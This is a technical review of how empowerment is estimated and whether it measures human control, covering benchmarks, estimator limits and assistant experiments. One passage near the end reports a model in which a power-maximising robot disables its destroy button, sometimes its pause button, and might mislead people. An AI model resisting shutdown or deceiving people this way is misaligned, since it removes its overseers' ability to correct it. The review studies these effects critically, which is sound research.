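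Another benchmark, *On the Properties and Estimation of Pointwise Mutual Information Profiles* (2023), shows that estimates can vary little between samples and still be far from the true value. It tested six estimators on ten samples of 5,000 points. On a normal distribution with 50 variables on each side, where the true value was 1.62 nats, one estimator averaged 1.87 nats with a spread of only 0.02, so its error was more than ten times its spread.

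Results also depend on the type of data. In Lee and Rhee's tests, all the estimators became inaccurate on normal data when 16 independent sources carried the shared information, but some remained accurate on images and text with the same number of sources. No estimator was best on all three types of data. A test on normal distributions can therefore be too hard as well as too easy. The images may be easier because the only shared information is a class that a simple classifier can recognise, a limitation Foresti and colleagues point out.

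Foresti and colleagues tested methods including nearest-neighbour, neural and diffusion-based ones, and also found that none was best overall. Nearest-neighbour methods did best with few variables, while diffusion-based ones remained more accurate at high values but needed more data. Neural lower bounds failed completely on raw colour photographs, but their errors fell to 0.03 nats or less when a separately trained network first compressed each photograph to 16 numbers. This supports using pretrained text vectors in empowerment estimators, provided that the vectors keep the features the agent can change.

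One nearest-neighbour method, WKL, had an error equal to the true value at all six levels tested on the compressed photographs. An estimator that always returned zero would have the same error. It would also pass any test in which the agent had no influence, so a world with zero empowerment is useful only alongside worlds where empowerment is above zero.

### Benchmarks that include the maximisation

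All of these suites fix the source in advance, so they are suitable for testing effective empowerment. Potential empowerment also requires a search for the best source. Mirkarimi, Rini and Farsad tested the search and the estimate together in *Neural Capacity Estimators* (2021) and in a longer study, *A Perspective on Neural Capacity Estimation* (2022). One network turns random numbers into channel inputs, and a second estimates the mutual information between inputs and outputs. Training alternates between the two networks, as Blahut–Arimoto alternates between source and decoder.

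Their main test was a channel with normally distributed noise, for which the capacity has a simple formula. The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten runs, in nats:

| Signal power relative to noise | True capacity | MINE | NWJ | SMILE | DINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.474 | 0.48 ± 0.05 | 0.47 ± 0.002 | 0.42 ± 0.09 | 0.39 ± 0.12 |
| 100 | 2.307 | 2.30 ± 0.005 | 2.30 ± 0.008 | 2.12 ± 0.07 | 2.21 ± 0.16 |
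| 10,000 | 4.605 | 4.51 ± 0.08 | 4.49 ± 0.04 | 4.42 ± 0.17 | 4.11 ± 0.23 |

MINE and NWJ score pairs of inputs and outputs directly, and SMILE does the same but limits extreme scores to reduce variation. DINE subtracts one entropy estimate from another, and Mirkarimi and colleagues suspect that the errors in the two estimates compound. They call MINE the most reliable method, but in their figures NWJ is nearly as good and varies less at the lowest and highest power.

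The ranking differs from the one for plain mutual information, where SMILE usually varies less than MINE. According to the 2025 rerun, InfoNCE performed best in Czyż and colleagues' tests, but its variance and bias were so high here that Mirkarimi and colleagues left it out of their results. A good score with a fixed source is therefore poor evidence that an estimator can also find the source that maximizes mutual information.

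The choice of input to the source network also made a large difference. For a channel that counts photons, the best source uses only a few brightness levels. At one power setting, a source network that received normally distributed random numbers reached 0.94 nats. When it received a few discrete values instead, it reached 1.44 nats, close to the 1.39 from an older numerical method. Both cases used MINE to estimate mutual information, so the normally distributed input caused the loss of a third of the value.

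### How precise the reference must be

For an optical channel whose capacity is unknown, Mirkarimi and colleagues could compare the estimates only with a lower and an upper bound. At one setting the bounds were 0.42 and 0.99 nats. Six methods gave values from 0.43 to 0.61, so the bounds ruled out none of them. On another channel, with a limit on peak power, the bounds were 0.910 and 0.927 nats, close enough to show that SMILE's estimate of 0.940 was too high.

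The capacity gap plays the same role in a gridworld. If it is at most g bits in every state, error in the reference can change an estimator's measured RMS error, or the difference between two states, by at most g bits. The centre of the dry room and the cell below it differ by 0.12 bits, so in a noisy world with similar differences a gap of 0.001 bits would be easily small enough. A gap of 0.1 bits would leave the order of some cells uncertain. The stopping rule in *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel* (2026) lets the user choose the tolerance in advance, and a sensible choice is one hundredth of the smallest difference the test has to detect.

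Sampling error also limits the precision of references built from recorded counts. Computing a separate reference from each half of the recordings gives a rough idea of the size of this error. If the two references differ by 0.05 bits in a typical state, the test cannot distinguish estimators whose errors differ by 0.01 bits. This comparison does not reveal the upward bias of plug-in estimates, because both halves share it.

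## How far do lessons from small worlds carry to large ones?

Researchers can learn more from a failure in a small world than from a success. A single gridworld where a method fails refutes the claim that it estimates empowerment accurately in every world. The failure is weaker evidence against a narrower claim, because an estimator that assumes smooth motion may fail beside a gridworld wall and still suit a robot arm with plenty of room to move.

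Some causes of failure don't depend on the size of the world. Mohamed and Rezende's read-out distorts values whenever β differs from 1, and EELMA's training leaves the same constants undetermined on a website as in a gridworld. Errors like these that appear in a 5 × 5 room should also appear in Crafter.

Success on a test shows only that the method can work in similar conditions. Most gridworld tests have few states, training data that cover them well, and exact values of a few bits. Large worlds usually differ in all three ways.

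### Ten rooms at once

An agent at the centre of the dry 5 × 5 room can reach 13 cells in two steps, which gives 3.70 bits. If the agent instead controls ten pieces, each at the centre of its own such room, and chooses a move for every piece at each step, its empowerment is 37.0 bits, because the capacities of independent channels add. That corresponds to 13¹⁰, or about 138 billion, reachable outcomes. Computing the exact value takes no more work than before, even though the world now has about 95 trillion states.

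Without the rules, a researcher would have to establish those 37 bits from recorded trials. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on how much anyone can certify in this way. They consider any procedure that turns N samples into a lower bound on mutual information and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the true distribution. For N of at least 50, the bound it returns will, with a probability of at least 96%, be no higher than

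2 ln N + 5 nats, or 2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits.

Certifying 37 bits therefore takes at least about 30,500 samples.

Many neural estimators have a much stricter limit. Methods like MINE compare real pairs of actions and outcomes with shuffled pairs, in which the action comes from one trial and the outcome from another. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) shows that, with N pairs of each kind and no other information, the bound such a method certifies cannot exceed log₂ N bits. Under that limit, the ten rooms would need about 2³⁷ samples, or 138 billion. McAllester and Stratos prove that the same limit applies even to someone who knows the exact distribution of real pairs and has to sample only the shuffled ones.

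The ten-room example shows where the cap comes from. A shuffled pair matches if its action really would have led to its outcome. If all outcomes are equally likely, only one pair in 138 billion matches, and the mutual information is high because matches are so rare. A million shuffled pairs will almost certainly contain no match. But if one pair in a million matched, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no match, and the mutual information would be only 20 bits. A bound that must hold in both cases cannot go much above 20 bits. The general limit is looser because a method can also look for coincidences among the real trials, and N trials form about N²/2 pairs.

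In a single room these limits hardly matter, since even the stricter one allows an estimate of 3.70 bits with 13 samples. An estimator's success there is no evidence that it can estimate 37 bits.

### Ways around the limit

The proof assumes that the procedure must work for every possible distribution. An estimator with a decoder has more information, because it sets its own source distribution, and it only has to measure how well the decoder recovers the actions. The decoder's score is an average, and McAllester and Stratos show that the sampling error of such an average shrinks as 1/√N if the loss is bounded.

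This makes a large difference in the ten rooms. The source can use one sequence for each reachable outcome, which gives the actions 37.0 bits of entropy. If the decoder gives 99% of its probability to the right sequence and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all of them, its loss on any trial is at most 44 bits. By their formula, about 5,000 fresh trials are then enough to certify 36 bits with 99% confidence. The hard part is training a decoder that good, because the agent will almost never see the same state twice.

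It also helps to know which actions belong to which room. If the agent chooses its moves in different rooms independently, the information in all ten rooms together is at least the sum of the separate amounts. A researcher can then certify nearly 3.7 bits for each room and add them up, for a total of nearly 37 bits.

The limit is a more serious obstacle for recordings of people, whose action probabilities are unknown. One option is to give up the guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose fitting one model to the outcomes alone and another to the outcomes given the input, then subtracting the two entropies. They tested this on normal distributions with 128 variables on each side and a true value of 106.3 nats. Their estimate was 104.2 nats, compared with 34.6 for MINE and 4.85 for a contrastive method, which had reached its ceiling. No bound certified from the roughly 384,000 training samples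 could exceed 31 nats, so an estimate can be accurate at values far too large to prove from the data. The test was favourable, though, because they tuned every method's settings to get as close as possible to the known answer.

They also applied the method to pairs of related news articles and estimated 120 bits. No one knows the true value, but when they shuffled the pairs, which should give zero, they got −2.4 bits. The same check works for empowerment if a simulator can replace the agent's commands with random ones.

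Another option is to rely on the influence having a simple structure. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* describes a test with 500 variables on each side, in which ten hidden variables carried all 4 bits of shared information. The method recovered the 4 bits from only 256 samples. When 100 hidden variables carried the same 4 bits, it recovered only part of them even with about 100,000 samples, and with 500 hidden variables it could not give a reliable estimate. Empowerment may therefore be much easier to estimate for an agent that firmly controls a few things than for one that slightly affects hundreds, even if its true value is the same for both.

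The paper also gives a test for too few samples. A researcher divides the data into two, three or more equal parts, estimates the mutual information in each, and plots the average against the number of parts. If the points lie close to a straight line, extending it to zero parts gives an estimate for unlimited data. If the line bends, the paper recommends reporting that the estimation failed. This test cannot reveal information that a pretrained network has discarded. For example, the paper's estimates settled quickly with a fixed image network, but they covered only the information that the network had kept.

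### Bits in a continuous world

In a gridworld, two outcomes count as different if they are at least one cell apart, but a continuous world has no such unit. If a robot could place its hand anywhere on a rail with perfect precision, it could encode a book in the decimal places of one position. *C-STEP* points out that empowerment is then infinite in every state, so it cannot rank them.

The usual solution is to assume some noise. Suppose the hand is equally likely to land anywhere in a band of width w around its target. If the targets cover a length L that is a whole multiple of w, the capacity is log₂(1 + L/w) bits. The table compares a posture that lets the hand reach 100 cm of rail with one that lets it reach 10 cm.

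| Width of the noise | Reach of 100 cm | Reach of 10 cm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 3.46 bits | 1.00 bit | 2.46 bits |
| 1 cm | 6.66 bits | 3.46 bits | 3.20 bits |
| 1 mm | 9.97 bits | 6.66 bits | 3.31 bits |

The robot and the rail are the same in every row. The constant shift that *C-STEP* derives is a good approximation only when the noise is small compared with the reach. With 10 cm of noise, the difference between the two postures shrinks as well.

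*C-STEP* drops the noise and defines empowerment as the logarithm of the volume the agent can reach. This removes the choice of noise but makes the value depend on the unit of length. For example, a reachable area of half a square metre gives −1 bit when measured in square metres and 12.3 bits in square centimetres. Changing the unit doesn't change the differences between states, which can be enough for control. In 100 simulated maps, a drone trained with this measure reached its goal up to 99% of the time, compared with 82% without it, even though the program estimated the reachable volume from only 150 sampled trajectories.

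Larger continuous systems require more such choices. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* simulates a flock of 125 agents. The researchers set the noise, the power available to each agent, and a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state count. They report that the choice of sensor matters. Their agents split into two bands heading in opposite directions, whereas in an earlier study, agents that kept many different future views available to them flew together. A value in bits has a clear physical meaning only if these settings come from the real system, for example from the measured error of its sensors.

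Behaviour alone cannot show which empowerment estimate is right. Zhao and colleagues tested their estimator on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. They expected empowerment to be highest when the robot stood upright, and counted it as a success when it stayed standing. When Chung and colleagues had a hopper maximise empowerment, it settled into a crouch, and they concluded that crouching gives more control than standing straight. Both conclusions may be right for the horizon, noise and linear approximation each study used, but neither study had an exact value to compare with.

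### EELMA on the web

EELMA's estimates had rank correlations of at least 0.80 with the reference in small text games. Song and colleagues then applied EELMA to WebArena, a set of working website copies where agents carry out tasks such as finding a printer's price range. No exact value is available there, so they compared the estimates with discounted reward, which is higher the sooner an agent completes its task.

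They tested four language models in four domains. They report rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between estimated empowerment and reward in GitLab, Reddit and Shopping Admin, but a flat relationship in Shopping. Across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was 0.39, higher than for any of the simpler measures they tried, such as how widely an agent's visits were spread (0.16) or how many different states it visited (−0.04). But even if the 16 points were independent, a correlation that far from zero would occur by chance about one time in seven.

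The strong results within domains also rest on very few agents. With four models and no ties, a rank correlation can only take values like 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so the reported figures probably count repeated training runs of EELMA as separate points. Their results for three of the models on Reddit tasks show how much the ranking can leave out:

| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Estimated empowerment |
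|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |

The model that completed the most tasks had the lowest estimate. Its reward was lower than GPT-4o's because it took more steps, but was still twice GPT-4o-mini's.

The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, did badly on Reddit tasks, but its estimated empowerment was similar to that of o3 and GPT-4o-mini. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the test site for external pages, most often the real Reddit. Song and colleagues say that this inflated the estimate. For Shopping, they suggest that reasoning about prices limited performance more than navigation did. Both explanations are plausible, but Song and colleagues proposed them after seeing the results.

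They also used τ-bench, in which agents handle customer-service requests with software tools, to compare three sizes of Qwen2.5. On airline tasks, estimated empowerment and reward both rose with model size, with empowerment going from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits. But three models would fall into the right order by chance one time in six, and the best and worst pass rates, 34% and 28% of 50 tasks, differ by only three tasks. On retail tasks, estimated empowerment fell with model size. The models passed only 3–7% of these tasks, and the smaller ones invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages, a variety that EELMA counted as influence.

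### Why reward is a weaker check

A reversed ranking doesn't necessarily mean that EELMA estimated empowerment badly. If different invalid commands reliably produce different error messages, the agent's actions determine what it sees next, and an exact calculation over those observations would count that influence too. The same is true of Qwen's visits to outside websites. An exact value would show whether the estimator had made a mistake or the definition included outcomes that nobody cared about, which a comparison with reward can't distinguish.

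An estimator can also pass this check without measuring empowerment well. Better models tend to browse more competently and earn more reward, so any measure of general competence would correlate with reward. Rank correlation would also miss errors of scale.

The theoretical link between empowerment and reward is also weak. Song and colleagues adapt a result that makes effective empowerment a lower bound on average reward. The result assumes that rewards are spread evenly over the states, that the agent can reach every state, and that it is exponentially more likely to choose actions with a higher expected reward. Web tasks violate the first assumption because they reward a few particular outcomes. Even where the assumptions hold, an agent with little empowerment can earn a high reward, because the result gives only a lower bound.

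Events with a known effect provide a somewhat better check. In Song and colleagues' password test, logging in gave agents access to many more pages. The estimate averaged 0.27 bits per run for typing valid login details and −0.09 for typing invalid ones. The difference has the expected sign, but no one knows how large it should have been.

### Checks between a gridworld and the web

Large worlds with a known capacity are easy to build. If the world is deterministic, counting the reachable states is enough, as *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* notes. The world can also be noisy if it consists of independent parts, because their capacities add. One room with a slippery floor gives 1.65 bits at its centre for a single step, so ten such rooms give 16.5 bits, and the calculation needs only a table with five rows.

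An estimator might do well in such a world only because the parts are separate. To test this, a researcher can scramble the observations with a reversible transformation, which leaves the capacity unchanged but hides the rooms from the estimator. Foresti and colleagues ran a similar test on estimators of mutual information, using trained neural networks as the transformations. All the estimators became considerably less accurate, even though the true values were the same.

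Linear systems with Gaussian noise have a capacity that can be computed exactly, even with hundreds of variables. They are most useful for testing estimators that don't assume linearity. Applying a reversible function, such as cubing, to each noisy outcome makes the test harder without changing the capacity. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, cubing the variables on one side made a linear method fail, while the neural estimators came close to the true value after enough training.

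A third check is to compute exact values for selected states of a simulator. This is possible because each state is a separate problem, as Mylonas and Moreno-Bote note. If a program can save and restore states, a researcher can pick 50 and try every short action sequence from each. With Crafter's 17 actions and a horizon of three, that is 4,913 sequences per state, or about 246,000 runs in total. If the 50 states are a random sample of those the agent visits and the estimator is within 0.2 bits of the exact value at all of them, the researcher can be 95% confident that the estimator's error exceeds 0.2 bits in fewer than 6% of visited states.

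Fixing the sequence of random numbers in a simulator makes its world deterministic. Counting the reachable states for many sequences and averaging the logarithms gives an upper limit on open-loop empowerment, apart from sampling error, because it treats the agent as if it knew the random events in advance. Suppose one random number decides whether any attempted move slips in the slippery room. From the centre, the agent can then reach all five cells in 80% of cases and only one in the rest, so the limit is 0.8 × log₂ 5, or 1.86 bits, while the true value is 1.65 bits. A decoder tested on fresh trials, with actions drawn from a known distribution, gives a lower limit.

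The test has to use the real simulator, not a learned copy. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, calculated from the true transition probabilities, from subjective empowerment, calculated from the agent's beliefs about them. Blahut–Arimoto can compute either exactly. In that study, subjective empowerment rose as an agent explored and its beliefs improved, so an increase may mean that the agent has learned more about the world without gaining any control.

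A researcher can enlarge a world in stages and see how the error changes. It helps to change one thing at a time, such as the number of rooms, the horizon or the size of the observations, and to decide whether the amount of data will grow with the world or stay fixed. A good result in a small world may not hold in a larger one. With 256 candidates, a perfect InfoNCE model returns 3.67 of the 3.70 bits in one room and 6.85 of 7.40 in two, but only 7.89 of 11.10 in three.

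More data may not help either. Foresti and colleagues averaged InfoNCE's error over several distributions with one variable on each side. With one size of network, the average error fell from 2.90 to 1.16 as the number of samples rose from 100 to 1,000, but only to 1.10 at 10,000. This leveling off indicates that the remaining error comes from the method, so a larger data set from the same world would remove little of it.

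## Does a correct empowerment value measure the control a person has?

An exact empowerment value can still be a poor measure of a person's control. Blahut–Arimoto removes the estimator's error, so if someone with a high exact value cannot get what they want, the problem is the measure itself or the researcher's choice of horizon, outcome and transition table. This is easier to check in a small world, where a program can use the same table to compute both a person's empowerment and their chance of reaching each possible goal.

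### How empowerment helps with an unknown goal

Salge, Glackin and Polani conjectured that seeking empowerment would help an agent with a wide range of goals. Ji and colleagues prove a version of this for worlds with finitely many states. Their agent learns a set of skills before it knows what reward it will face. Each state then receives a random reward, and the agent picks the skill with the highest expected reward. The rewards are independent and normally distributed around zero, with the same variance everywhere, so they favour no state. An agent with a single skill earns zero on average. Adaptation, J, is the average reward from the best skill, and it satisfies

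J ≥ I / (c √(2π)), with c ≈ 0.80,

where I is the mutual information between skill and end state, in nats. This guarantees about 0.34 units of reward per bit. If the skills achieve the capacity, I is the agent's empowerment.

The proof compares one skill with the average over all skills. Once the agent sees the rewards, its best skill does at least as well as the better of these two. Both have an expected reward of zero beforehand, so the reward of the better one averages half the average absolute difference between their rewards. For normally distributed rewards, that average difference depends only on how far the skill's distribution of end states is from the average distribution. A standard inequality then limits the mutual information when the distributions are close.

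The guarantee is loose, especially for agents with many options. Ji and colleagues set the reward variance equal to the number of states, so that splitting a state into identical parts doesn't change the result. On that scale, an agent that can choose between two outcomes with certainty has an adaptation of 0.80, but the bound guarantees only 0.34. With 16 such outcomes, the adaptation is 7.06 and the bound guarantees only 1.37.

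Ji and colleagues also show that empowerment measures how much committing to a skill reduces the number of attempts an agent needs. Suppose four exits lead to four different rooms. An agent that picks an exit at random each time needs four attempts on average to reach a particular room, while one that commits to the right exit needs one. The ratio is four, and its base-2 logarithm, 2 bits, is the agent's empowerment. In general, empowerment is the largest average of this logarithm that any set of skills can produce.

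### More bits, less benefit

A lower bound doesn't guarantee that the state with more empowerment offers better adaptation. In Ji and colleagues' counterexample, the agent can choose between two certain outcomes from one starting state. From another, it can choose among three, but it reaches its intended outcome with probability 23/30 (about 77%) and each of the others with probability 7/60. The first state has more empowerment than the second (1 bit against 0.57) but worse adaptation (0.80 against 0.95).

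Part of that advantage comes from the way they scale the rewards. Because the variance equals the number of outcomes, rewards are larger in the three-outcome case. If both starting states belong to one world with a common reward variance of 1, the order reverses by a small margin. A slightly more reliable agent restores the counterexample:

| Choice | Empowerment | Adaptation, variance equal to number of outcomes | Adaptation, variance of 1 |
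|---|---|---|---|
| Two certain outcomes | 1.00 bits | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Three outcomes, 77% reliable | 0.57 bits | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Three outcomes, 80% reliable | 0.66 bits | 1.03 | 0.59 |

When an action sometimes misses, empowerment falls more than expected reward does. Expected reward falls only in proportion to the misses, but the information falls sharply because an observer can no longer be sure which outcome the agent intended.

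High empowerment can also bring no benefit if the rewards vary only in ways the agent cannot affect. An agent that can enter any of 1,024 rooms has 10 bits of empowerment, but if the reward changes daily and is always the same in every room, the agent gains nothing by choosing between them. Ji and colleagues prove that their guarantee shrinks with the square root of the reward's smallest variance in any direction, where a direction is a pattern of differences between states. The guarantee is therefore zero if the reward never varies in some direction.

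In continuous worlds, skills can carry many bits even when their outcomes are very close together. Suppose 1,024 skills place a pen at 1,024 different points within half a millimetre of a spot on a desk. With a random stopping time and γ = 0.95, these skills carry 9.5 bits. If the reward changes by at most one unit per centimetre, their expected rewards differ by less than 0.1. Assuming noise would prevent this only if the noise were on the scale of the distances people care about.

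### Influence without success

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with two quantities that refer to goals. Attainment is the probability that a person would reach a goal if they pursued it. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and the route they take, or how much an observer would learn about the goal by watching. With N equally likely goals, it cannot exceed log₂ N bits. They prove that

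floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment,

where the directed information is the amount that the person's actual behaviour produces, and empowerment is the closed-loop value over whole routes.

The upper limits hold because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, and empowerment is a maximum over behaviours that include the person's own. The floor comes from considering an observer who sees the person's route and guesses the goal it fulfils. If no route can fulfil two goals, this observer is right at least as often as the person succeeds. Fano's inequality converts that success rate into a minimum amount of information. With two goals and a 90% success rate, the floor is 0.53 bits.

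The chain makes a low exact value more informative than a high one. A person who can reliably reach each of four separate goals must have at least 2 bits of empowerment. An exact value of 1.5 bits therefore rules this out, but even a value of 9 bits doesn't show that the person can reach any of the four.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine a robot that chooses between two interfaces for a person with four possible goals and three steps to act. One is a switchboard with seven switches that the person can flip freely, but it blocks all four goals. The other freezes the switches and lets the person go straight to any goal. On the switchboard, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 routes, or 9 bits of empowerment. The other interface has 13 routes, or 3.70 bits, because the person can go to any of the four goals at any of the three steps or stay put. An assistant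 that maximises the person's empowerment would therefore choose the switchboard, even though the person can't reach any goal there.

The switchboard still has higher empowerment than the useful interface when we count end states instead of routes, though the difference is smaller. Three flips can leave the seven switches in 64 arrangements, which gives 6 bits. The useful interface has five end states, which gives 2.32 bits.

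Even goal revelation can be high when the person always fails. In another example, an interface delivers whichever of two goals the person wants 90% of the time, and otherwise fails in the same way for both goals. Someone then swaps the wiring so that pursuing either goal produces the other. The success rate falls from 90% to zero, but goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits because the observer can learn the swap and infer the goal from the result.

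This example assumes that the person keeps using the controls as before. Someone who notices that two switches have been swapped can usually adapt, and their success rate then returns to 90%. The unchanged information correctly reflects that possibility, but it is misleading for people who do not notice the swap, have only one attempt, or face thousands of scrambled controls.

### How often the measures agree in random worlds

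Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also tested the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments that were not designed to separate them. Each environment has 50 states. In every state, a simulated person chooses one of eight actions, which leads to one of five outcomes, and each outcome is a possible goal. For each action, the program drew the five outcome probabilities at random, with every combination equally likely. The person takes the action most likely to reach their goal. Blahut–Arimoto computed empowerment with a capacity gap of at most 10⁻⁸ nats, so estimator error had practically no effect on the results.

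The chain held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits, and the floor 0.274 bits. The person's chance of reaching any given goal was roughly 47%.

The floor rises with attainment, so both rank these states in the same order. The floor's average Kendall correlation with empowerment was 0.58, meaning the two measures put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order. The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation was 0.75, and the same state came first on both in 57.8% of environments. Two unrelated measures would agree on the best of 50 states only 2% of the time, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the 57.8% with a coin flip. The state with the most goal revelation was, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

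The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell from 0.86 in worlds with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 in worlds with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Agreement is also more likely in these worlds, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, because every outcome is a goal and no controls are scrambled. Empowerment may therefore be a fair substitute for attainment where people could want any of the recorded outcomes, but the results do not support using it where nobody cares about most of them.

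### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose measuring human power by attainment directly. For each possible goal g, they calculate C(g), the probability that a person pursuing it would succeed, with a discount for delay. The person's individual power is

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals.

Someone who can reach any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, which equals their empowerment when the goals are the only outcomes. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from conditions that a measure of power should meet. For example, adding an unreachable goal must not change the result, and the power of two independent situations must add up. The exponent ζ, which must exceed 1, expresses a preference for reliable success. They consider 2 a natural choice.

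The table compares the measures when every outcome is a possible goal, the person acts perfectly and delay carries no penalty. It includes ζ = 1, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow.

| Choice | Empowerment | Individual power, ζ = 1 | Individual power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two certain outcomes | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Three outcomes, 77% reliable | 0.57 bits | 1.20 bits | 0.82 bits |
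| Two lotteries, each with its own two equally likely prizes | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 0.00 bits |
| Centre of the slippery 5 × 5 room, one step | 1.65 bits | 2.07 bits | 1.83 bits |

The lotteries show the difference most clearly. The prize always reveals which lottery the person chose, so empowerment is 1 bit, the same as for a choice between two certain outcomes. But they can give themselves only an even chance of winning any particular prize, and their individual power with ζ = 2 is zero. Individual power ranks the three-outcome choice above two certain outcomes when ζ is below about 1.5, and below them otherwise. Choosing ζ means judging how much people should value reliability, which can't be settled mathematically.

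Individual power can also allow for mistakes. Suppose a person chooses from a menu of k options, each of which fulfils a different goal, and is e^β times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one. Individual power is then highest at about

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this measure is highest for a menu of 19 options, at 2.40 bits. A menu of 100 options gives only 1.51 bits, because the person finds the right one just 17% of the time. Empowerment doesn't account for these mistakes, so it rises from 4.25 to 6.64 bits. Even with 19 options, the person picks the right one only 53% of the time, so many people might prefer a shorter menu.

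In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person gives a robot an order and makes a mistake 10% of the time. If each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%, obeying at once gives a discounted success rate of 0.89. Asking for one confirmation raises it to 0.96, and asking for two gives slightly less. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment has no reason to ask, because the capacity calculation leaves out human error.

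### Assistants in small worlds

There is little experimental evidence for individual power. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, trained a robot in a small gridworld where a locked door separated a person from their goal. The robot did not know the goal and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. But opening the door also increases the person's empowerment over a long enough horizon, so the experiment doesn't show that counting attainable goals works better than empowerment.

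Helping one person can also reduce another's control. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tested this in 5 × 5 grids with boxes, walls, an assistant, a user and a bystander. The researchers trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal. They then checked whether the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that moved at random. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 layouts per row:

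| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In every row, maximising empowerment did less harm than inferring goals, but the differences in the upper two rows could be due to chance. The large difference in the last row probably comes from how each assistant treats the bystander. The researchers suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and stops them. The empowerment-maximising assistant calculates the user's empowerment assuming the bystander will move at random, so it has less reason to step in.

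Some of the harm came from neglect. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant learned to leave the box there because freeing the bystander did not help the user. In another, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there.

The program that measured these losses probably missed part of the harm. For each possible first action, it simulated three steps in which everyone else, including the assistant, moved at random, and compared where the agent ended up. It therefore treated an assistant standing on the bystander's goal as if it might move away. The assistant's training affects the result only by changing which situations arise. An exact calculation that used the assistant's real policy in the transition table would include the continued blocking. The percentages also count layouts rather than bits, so they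 do not show how much control the bystanders lost.

The researchers also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less reward as a result.

A sum also allows an assistant to take everything from one person if another gains more. Heitzig and Potham combine the individual powers I_h of all the people h in a way that limits such trades:

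P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h), with ξ > 0.

With ξ = 1 and two people who have 1 bit each, P is zero. If one of them drops to 0 bits, P falls below zero however much the other gains. This protection is weaker in larger groups. With three people at 1 bit each, P rises if one person drops to 0 bits and the other two each end up with more than 2 bits.

Maximising a measure of human power can have unwelcome effects even when the calculation is exact. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, a robot can disable a button that pauses it and another that destroys it. In most cases it disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help to the person. It usually leaves the pause button working, but not if the person is too likely to press it or depends too heavily on the robot. Heitzig and Potham also expect that such a robot might mislead people about one another's behaviour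 when false beliefs would help those people reach more goals.

Empowerment has a similar problem with goals that close off options. In the simulated moon lander that Du and colleagues used for their human study, an assistant that gives too much weight to empowerment can prevent the player from landing, because a craft has fewer possible futures on the ground than in flight.

### Does empowerment avoid the need to know what people want?

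The main reply to these objections is that empowerment needs no model of human goals. A program can compute it from the transition table alone, if the table reflects how everyone else behaves. Individual power also requires a list of possible goals and a prediction of how the person would pursue each. Heitzig and Potham's robot will overestimate a person's power if it overestimates their skill, though it does not have to guess which goal the person has. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in such a model could lead to wishful thinking. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot could game the choice of goals, and they do not claim that any of these measures is a safe objective on its own.

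The advantage matters most when nobody can list the goals in advance. Ellis and colleagues' training method needed only examples of text people had written, with no record of the writers' goals. Ji and colleagues' bound also supports the reply in worlds with few states, because it applies when every state is equally likely to matter.

In most worlds, though, someone has to decide which features of the outcome count, and that decision reflects a view of what people want. If the recorded outcome on the switchboard is only which of the four goals the person has reached, the seven switches no longer affect the result. The switchboard then gives 0 bits and the useful interface 2.32, so the useful interface correctly scores higher. Leaving the switches out requires knowing that nobody cares about them, which takes less knowledge than predicting how a person would pursue each goal, but more than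 the transition table contains.

Once a system is in use, records of what people tried to do can replace some of the modelling. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a lower bound on goal revelation from two averages, the share of sessions in which people achieve their goal and the number of candidate goals a session fulfils, intended or not. With 16 candidate goals, a 90% success rate and an average of two goals fulfilled per session, the bound is 2.25 bits. If people never succeeded but the average session fulfilled two goals, the bound would be 0.19 bits, because consistently missing a goal also reveals something about it. Anyone using this bound to monitor human control therefore has to check the success rate as well. They also need to know what each person was trying to do, which empowerment was meant to make unnecessary.
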